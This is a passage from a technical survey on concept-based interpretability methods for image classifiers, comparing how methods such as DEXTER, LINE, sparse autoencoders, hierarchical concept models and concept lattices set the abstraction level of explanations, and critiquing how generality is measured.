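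In one DEXTER run for the class "patio", the pseudo-label changed from "window" to "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". The final label explains nothing because it repeats the class name, although Carnemolla and colleagues present the sequence as convergence on a meaningful word. DEXTER has no counterpart to RLPO's stopping threshold, and nothing else keeps the search away from class names. The sequence also doesn't move steadily from general to specific, since a courtyard isn't a kind of house.

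The vocabulary also restricts the level, because each blank takes a single entry and BERT's vocabulary splits rare words into pieces. Common words like "dog" and "lake" have their own entries, but "border collie" can't fit into one blank. Many common nouns are at the basic level, the middle level at which people usually name things. With one blank, DEXTER therefore probably favours that level, whichever network it explains.

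### What people saw in the pictures

Carnemolla and colleagues compared pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer in a study with 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The pictures represented hidden neurons of Robust ResNet-50. The neurons came from Salient ImageNet, a dataset that lists the five most important neurons for each class and labels each as responding to the object itself or to something incidental.

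Each worker saw 15 generated pictures, chosen at random from those made by DiffExplainer and DEXTER. Next to each was a real photograph with a heat map of the area that activated the neuron. The workers had to say whether the generated picture resembled the highlighted area in shape, colour, texture, material, meaning, context, several of these, or none, and justify each answer in writing. On average, each neuron received 10.38 answers for DiffExplainer and 10.82 for DEXTER.

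Carnemolla and colleagues grouped shape, texture and colour as perceptual features, and meaning, context and "several elements" as conceptual ones. They report that participants preferred DEXTER for conceptual features and DiffExplainer for perceptual ones. Participants were describing resemblances, so "preferred" means only that they gave conceptual answers more often for DEXTER and perceptual answers more often for DiffExplainer. DEXTER also received fewer "none" answers.

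The methods differed significantly (χ² = 15.36, *p* = 0.032). In follow-up analysis, the difference came mainly from the conceptual and "none" answers, so DiffExplainer's advantage on perceptual features is less certain.

The difference is also small. With 15 answers from each of 100 workers, χ² = 15.36 gives a Cramér's V of √(15.36/1500), or about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The test also treats all the answers as independent, although about ten people judged each neuron for each method, so one bad picture could produce ten "none" answers. With *p* at 0.032, accounting for this dependence might make the result non-significant.

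Still, the direction makes sense. Both methods use Stable Diffusion, but a free vector can lie far from any word the generator was trained on. Carnemolla and colleagues observe that DiffExplainer's pictures are often abstract patterns. A noun after "a picture of a" is more likely to produce a recognisable object or place. So restricting the prompt to words can change the kind of concept that the same kind of generator produces.

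The study provides evidence about the order from texture to object, which is a separate matter from generality. DiffExplainer's concepts might even be more general. One of its pictures for "padlock" showed a pattern of wood, and far more kinds of objects are wooden than are padlocks. A worker who answers "texture" may well be looking at a more general concept than one who answers "meaning".

DEXTER and DiffExplainer differ in more than the form of the prompt. DEXTER also uses pseudo-labels and BERT, which favours some words over others when filling the blank. The objectives may have differed too. When DiffExplainer explains a hidden neuron of a class, its published procedure for Salient ImageNet maximises the class output together with the neuron, which could pull the pictures towards the class and away from what the neuron responds to, whereas DEXTER's loss can target the neuron alone. Because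 DEXTER used a single blank for these pictures, the study provides no evidence about longer prompts.

A better test would keep the program, objective and neurons the same and change only whether the learned vector has to match a word.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

DiffExplainer and DEXTER need gradients, so every part of the chain has to be differentiable. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using a language model to suggest what a neuron responds to and testing each suggestion with generated pictures.

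LINE keeps a scoreboard of concepts for each neuron. It first measures the neuron's response to 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then starts the scoreboard with the five best labels and five random ones. The language model Llama 3.1 8B proposes a new concept based on the scoreboard. For instance, it might propose "red fruit" after seeing "strawberry" and "cherry". Stable Diffusion XL then generates five pictures of the concept, using the template "A realistic photo of a …" with varying angles and lighting. The concept's score is the neuron's mean activation on these pictures.

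After ten rounds, LINE prompts the language model to generalise the top three concepts. It scores the resulting concept like any other and returns the highest-scoring concept overall. In one example, a neuron's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the summary step then suggested "physical exercise".

The instruction pushes the level up, but the scoring pushes it back down. If the pictures of a broad concept are a mixture of pictures of its parts, with shares *wⱼ*, then

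$$\text{score(broad)} = \sum_j w_j \cdot \text{score(part}_j) \le \max_j \text{score(part}_j)$$

Suppose strawberries score 6 and cherries 4. If half the pictures of "red fruit" show strawberries and half show cherries, "red fruit" scores 5, which is lower than "strawberry". It can score higher than "strawberry" if some pictures show a higher-scoring fruit, such as raspberries, or if the generator happens to produce five unusually high-scoring pictures. DEXTER's running average also tends to favor specific concepts, because "animal" can't easily score higher than the highest-scoring single animal.

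Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on several networks, and LINE had the highest AUC on every one, with an overall mean of 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a picture of the described concept excites the neuron more than a control picture does. A high AUC is good evidence that the descriptions are relevant, but weaker evidence that they are at the right level of abstraction. If a neuron responds to all red fruit, "strawberry" and "red fruit" could both get an AUC close to 1.

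Older methods also have trouble getting the level of abstraction right. They typically give a language model, or a similar captioning model, the inputs that most activate a neuron and have it describe them. Zaigrajew and colleagues say the resulting descriptions are often too specific for neurons in image networks. For neurons in language models, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) say in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that the descriptions are often too broad or generic, and that they also vary with the wording of the prompt and the model that writes them. In one of their examples, sentences about childhood memories, the power of science and a rewarding career get the description "Personal experiences or opinions".

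The choice of examples could make a label too specific or too general. Suppose a neuron responds to anything striped, but most strongly to zebras. If the language model is given only the ten strongest examples, they may all be zebras, and "zebra" is a reasonable answer. Adding weaker examples, such as shirts and awnings, rules out "zebra" and makes "stripes" more likely, but "patterned things" and "objects" would also fit. Excluding those requires examples of spotted and plain things that leave the neuron inactive.

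When the examples fit concepts at several levels of abstraction, the instructions in the prompt determine the level. For the same neuron, an instruction to be specific could easily produce "zebra stripes", while an instruction to summarise what the examples share could produce "patterns". This difference would come from the person who wrote the instruction.

Researchers can check a description by having a second language model use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The model should predict activity where there is none if the description is too broad, and miss some activity if it is too narrow. But Feldhus and Kopf note that a high score may partly reflect how well the second model guesses. High scores are also rare. In the first large project of this kind, on the language model GPT-2 XL, only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

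### Why synonyms stay at one level

The text version of RLPO instructs a language model, Mistral-7B, to propose synonyms, which keeps the abstraction level almost constant. To score words for the film-review classifier, Taparia and colleagues use lists of positive and negative texts in place of class images, and strings of gibberish in place of random images. They then fine-tune Mistral-7B on the classifier's preferences.

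Synonyms apply to nearly the same things, so they have nearly the same level of abstraction. "Animal" is not a synonym of "tiger" because it also applies to many other things.

The published word lists show only small shifts in abstraction level. For "issues", Mistral gave "problems", "concerns", "matters", "challenges" and the somewhat narrower "disputes". For "address", it gave "communicate" and the narrower "speak". A user who wants a different level would do better to change the instruction, for example by asking for broader terms, as LINE does in its last step.

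### What a user can control

With a prompt-based method, a user can choose the template, the vocabulary and the number of words. Carnemolla and colleagues tested the effect of the number of words in DEXTER by comparing the one-blank sentence with a six-blank one, "a picture of a … with … and …" and so on. For each of 30 classes, they generated 100 pictures from the final prompt and counted how many the network assigned to the right class. The average was 44% with one blank and 75% with six. The longer sentence did better only when pseudo-labels were used. Without them, the averages were 24% with one blank and 12% with six.

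Each extra word in the prompt should also make the concept more specific, because there are fewer dogs in snow with a harness than dogs overall. But this holds only if Stable Diffusion draws everything in the prompt. The percentages also don't measure generality.

Removing words from the vocabulary can also change the level. Carnemolla and colleagues ran DEXTER four times on a classifier that recognises blonde hair, each time excluding the words it had already found. The four words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". "Person" is more general than "woman" or "girl", although the network, the generator and the template were the same in every run. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) goes further and arranges the whole vocabulary in a hierarchy beforehand.

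Setting the level of a concept through a prompt or vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the network works at that level. With the prefix "A texture of", DiffExplainer searches for the best texture even if the network relies entirely on shape. The user at least needs to compare how strongly the best texture and the best shape activate the network, and even then, a difference may arise because the generator is better at drawing one than the other.

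Carnemolla and colleagues tried to rule out such influences by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The network still assigned 76.8% of the pictures to the right class, compared with 75.4% without the misleading word. DEXTER evidently depends less on its starting word than RLPO does on its seeds. But both conditions used the same BERT and Stable Diffusion models, so any bias in those models would have affected both results.

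Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate the two. They added visual cues from DEXTER's written reports to simple prompts and again counted how many of 100 pictures the network recognised. The count was 0 for "A picture of a puck" and rose to 79 when they added "ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations". This may be because the network recognises a puck only when hockey players are in the picture, or because Stable Diffusion draws one only when the prompt mentions hockey.

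## Methods that fix levels in advance

Methods that extract concepts work with pieces of real photographs or with patterns in the network's activations. They need no image generator, so they don't depend on whether Stable Diffusion can draw a puck without hockey players. Other methods train a network to use named concepts from the start. In both cases, an analyst chooses settings that affect the abstraction level, usually before seeing any concepts.

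### Segment size and layers

ACE groups similar segments of the class photographs, and its main setting is segment size. A large segment might show a whole zebra, a medium one a head and a small one a patch of stripes. To judge similarity, ACE enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, passes it through the network and compares the activations. The analyst chooses the sizes, the photographs limit what the segments can show, and the network's activations determine the groups.

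Segment size mainly affects where a concept falls between texture and object, not how general it is. A group of small striped patches could represent "stripes" or "zebra stripes", and if every patch comes from a zebra, we can't tell which from the photographs alone.

CRAFT, a later extraction method, lets the analyst split a concept by going back to an earlier layer. It takes *n* crops of the class images and records *p* activations for each, none of them negative. This gives a table *A* with *n* rows and *p* columns, which CRAFT approximates as the product of two smaller tables:

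$$A \approx UW^{\top}$$

Each of the *r* columns of *W* is a concept, and *U* gives the strength of each concept in each crop. To split a concept, CRAFT takes the crops in which that concept is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer and factorises those. This can help because things with different activations at an earlier layer may have almost the same activations at a late one. For example, a late-layer concept that covers animal heads might split into ears and muzzles.

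The analyst chooses *r*, which layers to use and how many splits to make, while the activations determine where each split falls. A sub-concept comes from fewer crops than its parent, so it is usually narrower. But the factorisation doesn't measure generality, and a sub-concept can be more general than its parent, as ears are more general than tiger heads.

### Dictionary size

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a dictionary of features, using only a few features for each input. For a list of activations *x* and a dictionary of *K* features, the reconstruction is

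$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here *dⱼ* is the direction of feature *j*, *fⱼ(x)* is its strength, and *b* is a constant. The strength is zero for most features. The analyst chooses *K*, and a larger *K* tends to split broad features into narrow ones.

Adding features to an autoencoder's dictionary can replace a general concept with more specific ones. Suppose a layer has two activations, poodles give (1, 0.2), beagles give (1, −0.2), and only one feature may be active at a time. With one feature in the dictionary, the best choice is the direction (1, 0), which stands for "dog" and leaves a squared error of 0.04 for each picture. With two features, the autoencoder can represent each breed exactly, which reduces the error to zero but leaves the dictionary without a feature for "dog".

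*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) reports this in a language model. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, each for a different kind of base64 text.

The analyst therefore can't tell in advance what level a given dictionary size will produce, as with RLPO's η. The data also affect the level, since splitting a common category reduces the total error more than splitting a rare one. An autoencoder trained on many dogs and few cars could have separate features for poodles and beagles but only one for all cars.

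Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, train several sizes together. The first few features must rebuild the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2 + \text{a sparsity term}$$

*M* is the list of sizes, and the reconstruction for size *m* uses only the first *m* features. In the dog example, suppose the sizes are one and three, and up to two features can be active. Because the reconstruction for size one uses only the first feature, that feature still represents "dog", and the other two add the small differences between the breeds.

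The extra requirement usually makes the full reconstruction somewhat worse. The analyst still chooses the sizes, and being early only means that a feature reduces the error for many inputs. Such a feature could be common but very specific, such as a watermark on a third of the photographs.

### Letting a neuron select from several levels

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user write the concepts, with a separate list for each level of detail. A segmentation model then assigns every pixel of every test picture to a concept on the list. For each neuron, the software searches for a combination of up to three concepts, such as "bird AND white", that best matches the places where the neuron is active. The score is the overlap between the active area *A* and the concept's area *M*:

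$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels. "Bird" covers 400 pixels, including 95 of the active ones, so it scores 95/405, or 0.23. "Red wing" covers 80 pixels, including 60 active ones, so it scores 60/120, or 0.50. "Red wing tip" covers 20 pixels, all active, and scores 0.20. A concept therefore scores lower if it is too broad or too narrow, whereas the mean activation that LINE uses tends to favour specific concepts.

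A user who supplies one list chooses its level. When the user supplies all the lists together, the neuron's activations determine which of their levels scores best. In an example from La Rosa and Gilpin, a neuron in a bird classifier matched species and coloured birds on one list and body parts on another. The combined lists gave the highest score, but the separate lists revealed matches that the three-concept limit would otherwise have hidden.

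They applied the method to 2,048 neurons of this classifier. For the strongest activations, the average overlap was 0.077, compared with 0.029 for a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, which often gave labels as broad as "bird" or "animal". The overlap is more than twice as large, but 0.077 is still a poor fit.

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. For the bird classifier, explanations using the user's lists averaged 4.30 for relevance to the task, while those using the fixed vocabulary averaged 2.59. The average ratings for whether the concepts had the right level of detail were almost equal, at 3.27 and 3.22. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that people who aren't bird experts find it hard to give "bird" a low rating. This fits the finding by Rosch and colleagues that "bird" was the basic level for the students they tested.

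The segmentation model also affects the result. In a test on a scene classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin compared explanations based on human-labelled pixels with explanations based on machine-labelled ones. For the strongest activations, only 56% of the labels agreed. They attributed some of the disagreement to level of detail, which affected 12% of the concepts. Extraction removes the image generator, but this version adds a segmentation model, which has its own biases.

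### Finding sub-concepts under coarse labels

A different approach is to build the hierarchy into the network. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) presents Concept Splitting, a five-step method that starts with coarse labels, such as "contains vegetables", and searches for narrower concepts beneath them.

1. The analyst labels the training images with coarse concepts and trains a concept embedding model (CEM), a network that predicts the concepts first and then uses them to predict the class. For each concept, the CEM produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the probability *p* that the concept is present: $c = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$.
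2. The software runs the CEM on the training images and stores the mixed vector for "vegetables" from each one. It separates the images where *p* is above 0.5 from the rest.
3. It trains one sparse autoencoder on the vectors from images with vegetables and another on the vectors from images without. A feature of the first might respond to onions, and a feature of the second to something that appears only when there are no vegetables.
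4. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept. An image gets the label "onions" if it activates the feature above a threshold, and images without vegetables never get it.
5. The analyst trains a new network, a hierarchical CEM (HiCEM), on the coarse labels and the new ones together.

In the HiCEM, the vector for "vegetables present" is a weighted mixture of the vectors for onions, carrots and so on. The probability of "vegetables" also comes from the sub-concepts:

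$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^{+} + 1 - p^{-}\big)$$

Here *p*⁺ is the probability of the most likely sub-concept that requires vegetables, and *p*⁻ is the probability of the most likely one that rules them out. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, the probability of vegetables is (0.9 + (1 − 0.2))/2 = 0.85. A user can correct the network at either level. If she marks onions as present, the software also marks vegetables as present and recomputes the class.

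Hill and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST-ADD), simple shapes, birds (CUB), animals (AwA2), computer-rendered kitchens (PseudoKitchens) and ImageNet. The AUC in the table measures how well a sub-concept's scores separate images that contain the sub-concept from images that don't. The control is a HiCEM that received no labels for the sub-concepts.

| Dataset | Class accuracy, CEM | Class accuracy, HiCEM | Sub-concept AUC, control | Sub-concept AUC, HiCEM |
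|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | 92% | 92% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| SHAPES | 89% | 87% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CUB | 76% | 74% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| AwA2 | 98% | 98% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| PseudoKitchens | 66% | 65% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet | 79% | 78% | – | – |

The extra level lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The AUC for the coarse concepts stayed within 0.02 of the CEM's on every dataset. Correcting sub-concepts usually raised class accuracy, but some corrections had no effect or lowered it slightly.

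The sub-concept AUCs are less impressive than they look, because Hill and colleagues counted only the features that matched a sub-concept on their prepared list with an AUC above 0.7. The averages therefore leave out most of the failures. The researchers also dropped the unmatched features before training the HiCEM. The candidates came from the CEM's vectors, but a human-written list determined which were kept, and so helped to set the level of abstraction.

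ImageNet has no labels for sub-concepts, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people whether each sub-concept was an example of its parent. The answer was "yes" in 60.6% of cases and "they are the same" in another 7.3%. Hill and colleagues report the sum, 67.9%, compared with 4.0% for random words. For abstraction level, 60.6% is the better figure, since a sub-concept that means the same as its parent isn't any narrower. People also agreed that the pictures showed the named sub-concept in only 54.8% of cases, though some of the failures may be good features that CLIP named badly.

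A follow-up paper, *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), adds another level with Multi-Level Concept Splitting. This method gives each feature of the sparse autoencoder its own smaller dictionary, which can be active only when the feature is. "Apple" can then have "red apple" beneath it, although the analyst labelled neither. On a new version of the kitchens dataset, the average AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their varieties. Class accuracy was 58%, compared with 57% for a HiCEM with one fewer level.

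The design would allow any number of levels, but Hill and colleagues stopped at two discovered levels to simplify evaluation. The depth of the hierarchy therefore reflects an experimental choice, not a property of the network.

### Levels based on the class labels

HIL-CBM, the two-level network by Xie and colleagues, takes its levels from the labels it predicts. GPT-4 first groups the classes into broader categories, such as placing Tibetan mastiff under dog. It then lists features that help recognise each category and each class, which gives one set of concepts for "dog" and another for "Tibetan mastiff". The network predicts the category from the first set and the class from the second.

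How general the upper level is depends on GPT-4's grouping and varies between datasets. GPT-4 sorted 1,000 ImageNet classes into 61 categories (about 16 classes each), 200 bird species into 70 (about three each) and 365 kinds of scene into nine (about 41 each).

On ImageNet, HIL-CBM predicted the correct class for 75.54% of images and the correct category for 81.50%. A network with the same number of concepts on a single level reached 72.09% for classes. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the hierarchy, but it seems to come more specifically from the training that ties the two levels together. When they kept both levels but removed this training, class accuracy was only 72.03%. The training makes both levels respond to the same parts of the picture and penalises mismatched pairs of labels such as "golden retriever" and "cat". Even with it, the predicted class belonged to the predicted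 category for only 84.40% of images.

In a study with 50 people, HIL-CBM's explanations scored 3.39 out of 5 for helping them understand the classification, compared with 2.85 for an earlier single-level model. This is some evidence that two levels help, although the two-level explanations also contain more information.

*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari et al., 2026) defines level by counting the classes that share a set of attributes. Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to treating abstraction level as generality. The method starts with a table of classes and their attributes. Dogs, cats and tigers share "animal" and "vertebrate", but only cats and tigers also share "feline", so the set {animal, vertebrate} is more general than {animal, vertebrate, feline}. A concept lattice arranges all such sets, with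 the classes that share them, from general to specific.

To match the lattice to the network, the software takes the activations at the end of each block of layers and sorts the training images into *n* clusters, where *n* is the number of classes. For block *j*, it computes

$$D_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\text{number of different classes in cluster } k)$$

It also computes the average number of classes per set at each lattice level and assigns each level to the earliest block where *Dⱼ* is no larger than that average. Suppose *Dⱼ* is 9, 6, 4 and 2 for four blocks. A level with an average of seven classes goes to the second block, and one with an average of 2.5 goes to the fourth. The analyst then trains the network to predict those attributes at their assigned blocks.

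The resulting network reached 91.88% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 88.27% for an ordinary concept model. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, it reached 79.47%, compared with 76.63% for the ordinary model. However, a simpler version that put all the attribute sets after the last block reached 82.41% on CIFAR-100, so spreading the levels through the network isn't always best.

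### The price of an explicit level

With these methods, the user knows what level an explanation is on, which isn't possible with RLPO. But when the analyst supplies the levels, the methods can only match the network to the nearest one. If a network responds to striped animals and the lists contain only "animal" and "tiger", one of these will score best, and the explanation will be at the wrong level.

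Training a network with the levels built in avoids this mismatch, but the resulting explanations apply only to that network. A HiCEM's concepts don't explain why GoogleNet labels a photograph "tiger", even if both networks learned from the same pictures and give the same answers. This approach suits someone who wants to build an interpretable classifier, but not someone investigating an existing one.

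High accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concepts as named, either. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) trained an ordinary single-level concept model on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, using random dictionary phrases as concepts. It still reached 89.20% accuracy, compared with about 91% for sensible concepts. In one of their examples, a model activated "side doors" for a cat. If a concept score carries information unrelated to its name, we can learn little about the network from how general the name is.

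Their own model arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point a small set of concepts. Its accuracy was 91.59% with sensible concepts and fell to 76.46% with random phrases, so it depends more on which concepts are used. The tree comes from CLIP's image embeddings, so another network determines the levels before training starts. When the total number of concepts was fixed, deeper trees were less accurate because each branching point had fewer concepts.

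A senseless hierarchy can lower accuracy, at least on harder datasets, but sensible hierarchies give such similar accuracy that it can't be used to choose between them. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Wang and Paschke got 60.35% with a random tree, 71.24% with the tree from CLIP, and 70.84% with a tree built from a trained classifier's weights. When Vemuri and colleagues replaced their lattice with a hierarchy written by GPT-4, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all three datasets.

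### Whether deeper layers are more abstract

Deeper layers generally hold more abstract concepts, as is commonly assumed, if abstraction means the order from texture to object. If it means generality, earlier layers tend to hold the more abstract concepts.

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) traced concepts through two small networks. The first had three layers and sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Its 21 concepts had three levels: strokes, shapes made of strokes, and digits. The second had five layers and sorted animals into carnivores and herbivores. Its 49 concepts had four levels, from colours and textures to the kind of animal.

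A visualisation tool produces an image of the pattern learned by each filter, a small pattern detector inside a layer. The software lays this image over an input picture, runs the result through the network and scores how relevant each concept is. It then compares filters in neighbouring layers. If the scores for "cornered shape" in one layer and "digit 7" in the next rise and fall together across many pictures, it records a flow from the first concept to the second.

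Scores shifted towards the higher levels in deeper layers. For the digit 7, strokes and curves led to a cornered shape and then to the digit. For seals, "black" and "furry" led to body parts, then to traits such as "fast", and finally to "seal". But the concepts that Mu and colleagues place at the top are the most specific, since far more things are black or furry than are seals. If abstraction is measured by generality, it therefore falls with depth.

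The evidence for individual layers is also indirect, because the software runs every altered picture through the whole network before scoring it. A score for a filter in the first layer therefore depends on all the later layers too.

When Mu and colleagues classified the links between pairs of filters in the digit network, the most common type had flows both up and down. They take this as a sign that low-level and high-level concepts interact in both directions. It may have a simpler cause, since a link counts as two-way if it has even one flow up and one down. If a link has five flows, and each is independently as likely to go up as down, all five will go the same way only one time in 16.

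Cutting these links showed that they matter. In the digit network, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, once the pruning reached roughly 30%. Removing nearly 95% of the other connections still left accuracy at around 60%. However, connections between filters with closely related activity could be important whatever the concepts are called, so the result doesn't confirm the levels.

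The change from general to specific isn't always gradual. Vemuri and colleagues found that an ordinary concept model kept animal classes mixed together until its last block. They used a lattice to train their own network to go from general to specific step by step, so one of its clusters narrowed from a mixture of classes to things associated with water, then birds, and finally black swans.

Three different lattice levels at the third block of the animal network gave final accuracies of 92.20%, 91.61% and 91.77%. The same depth could therefore hold concepts of quite different generality with little effect on accuracy.

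General concepts remain in later layers. Kim and colleagues detected colours at every layer they tested. Choosing an earlier layer is therefore an unreliable way to get a more general concept, and the user still has to check the level of the resulting concept.

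## Measuring how abstract a generated concept is

A measure of a concept's abstraction level should change when the concept becomes more general and stay the same when only the style or quality of the pictures changes. None of the measures in use does this alone. They measure properties that often accompany generality, such as how different the pictures look from the class, so they are misleading when a concept has such a property without being more general, or the reverse.

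### Resemblance to the class

The RLPO paper measures how much the concept pictures look like photographs of the class. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, called its embedding. For a concept picture with embedding *u* and a class photograph with embedding *v*, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taparia and colleagues compared RLPO with three extraction methods, CRAFT, EAC and Lens. They used CLIP and the image classifier ResNet50 as encoders.

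| Method | Concepts | TCAV score | Similarity to class, CLIP | Similarity to class, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 1 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Lens | 3 | 1.0 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.42–0.50 |
| CRAFT | 3 | 1.0 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.44–0.57 |
| RLPO | 3 | 1.0 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.02–0.04 |

RLPO's concepts have the same TCAV score as the others but look much less like the class. But low similarity can have several causes. For the class "tiger", striped cloth could get a similarity score of 0.5 because stripes are general, an oxcart because it is irrelevant, and a smeared orange shape because the generator drew a tiger badly.

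The perfect TCAV scores don't rule out irrelevant pictures either, because pictures with nothing in common can also get a perfect score. At the layer where the original TCAV pictures of dots scored 0.00, the random pictures on the other side of the boundary scored 1.00. The direction towards the random pictures is the exact opposite of the direction towards the dots, so whenever one set scores 0, the other scores 1.

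The paper also gives Euclidean distances between the CLIP embeddings, 10.5 to 10.7 for RLPO and 7.2 to 8.5 for the rest. These add almost no information to the cosine similarities. If all embeddings have length *L*, the squared distance is 2*L*²(1 − cos), and a value of *L* between 10.4 and 11.0 reproduces the distance in every row.

### What a similarity of 0.5 means

With CLIP, a value of 0.5 probably means that RLPO's pictures have almost nothing in common with the class, even though 0.5 suggests that they still share a good deal.

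*Mind the Gap* (2022) shows that embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated inputs have a clearly positive cosine. The effect doesn't depend on training. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.99. One cause is that many networks replace negative activations with zero, and two vectors without negative entries can't have a negative cosine. Restrepo et al. (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, expect an even narrower cone for medical images, because these look more alike than everyday photographs. The same cosine would then be weaker evidence of similarity between two X-rays than between two everyday photographs.

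A baseline for ImageNet photographs comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They wanted to know how narrowly each neuron in CLIP specialises, so they averaged the similarity of all pairs of pictures, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the neuron:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j \cos(u_i,u_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j}$$

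Here *aᵢ* is the neuron's activation on picture *i*, rescaled to between 0 and 1. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but the reported scores reach 1.00, which makes sense only for a weighted average.) CLIP's own neurons respond somewhat to all kinds of pictures, so their scores should be close to the average for random pairs. That score was 0.48 with a CLIP encoder and 0.01 with DINOv2, an encoder that learns from pictures without captions.

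One can rescale the RLPO figures so that 0 means "as similar as random photographs":

$$\frac{\cos - 0.48}{1 - 0.48}$$

After this correction, RLPO's concepts score 0.02 to 0.08, and the extracted concepts score 0.40 to 0.56. Both ranges are close to those in the ResNet50 column, so the two encoders largely agree once CLIP's scores are adjusted so that unrelated pictures score about zero. The correction is approximate because Taparia and colleagues don't name their version of CLIP and their concept pictures aren't photographs. It makes the result less favorable to RLPO, whose concepts resemble the class only about as much as random pictures do. This could mean that the concepts are general or that they are irrelevant.

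Taparia and colleagues also compare the zebra concepts "stripes", "running" and "mud" with each other. They describe the cosines of 0.67 to 0.73 as low, although they describe 0.69 to 0.77 as high in the comparison with the class. The comparison between concepts may use averages over whole sets of pictures, which would raise the values, but readers can't judge either range without a baseline from unrelated pictures.

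The baseline also varies with the pictures. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average of about 0.3 on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. That average drops to zero when the mean embedding is subtracted from each picture's embedding. Subtracting the mean is safer than borrowing 0.48 from another study, because it takes the baseline from the pictures being studied.

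Even within one collection, some pictures are more similar to the rest on average than others are. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) calls this average similarity a picture's conformity and links high conformity to common themes. A generator that tends to produce ordinary scenes would therefore score higher on similarity to any class, making one that tends to produce odd compositions seem more "abstract".

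### Position in a taxonomy

Generality is a matter of how many kinds of thing a concept fits, so a more direct measure counts kinds. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns from general to specific, and each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a place in it. The user has an independent classifier assign every concept picture to a class. A program then looks for the most specific category that contains all these classes. If that category covers *n* of the 1,000, its information content is

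$$\text{IC} = -\log_2 \frac{n}{1000}$$

Each halving of the number of classes adds one bit, so a higher value means a more specific concept.

| Most specific shared category | Classes covered | Information content |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 1,000 | 0 bits |
| animal | 398 | 1.3 bits |
| big cat | 6 | 7.4 bits |
| tiger | 1 | 10.0 bits |

The six big cats are leopard, snow leopard, jaguar, lion, tiger and cheetah.

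One wrong label can badly distort a measure based on the category that all the pictures share. If nine pictures show tigers and the classifier wrongly labels the tenth an oxcart, the only category they all share is something like "object", at about 0 bits. A better method is to find the shared category for each pair of pictures and average the bits. Of the 45 pairs, 36 are two tigers (10.0 bits) and nine are a tiger and an oxcart (about 0), so the average is 8.0 bits.

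Pach and colleagues used pairs in this way, but counted steps down the taxonomy instead of bits. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has nested dictionaries, on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. They sized its five groups of features to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most and averaged the depth of the category each pair shared. From the first group to the last, the average depths were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06.

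They read this as a sign that the learned hierarchy can match the human one. The trend is in the right direction, but the first group, which has only three features, is out of order, and the whole range covers little more than one step of the taxonomy. The photographs also came with species labels, whereas generated pictures would have to be labelled by a classifier, whose mistakes would add to the noise.

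Counting ImageNet classes is biased by the choice of classes. ImageNet has 118 breeds of dog, which puts "dog" at 3.1 bits, but only two members of the horse family, sorrel and zebra, which puts the whole family at 9.0 bits, almost as specific as "tiger". Counting steps doesn't solve this, because biologists and dictionary makers divide some branches much more finely than others.

Concepts that cut across the taxonomy, such as stripes, are a worse problem, because ten striped objects of different kinds would get about the same score as ten objects with nothing in common. An alternative is to count the classes that have the attribute, as Vemuri and colleagues did with a ready-made table. If 30 of the 1,000 classes were typically striped, "striped" would have 5.1 bits. But somebody has to name the attribute first, and the name may be wrong.

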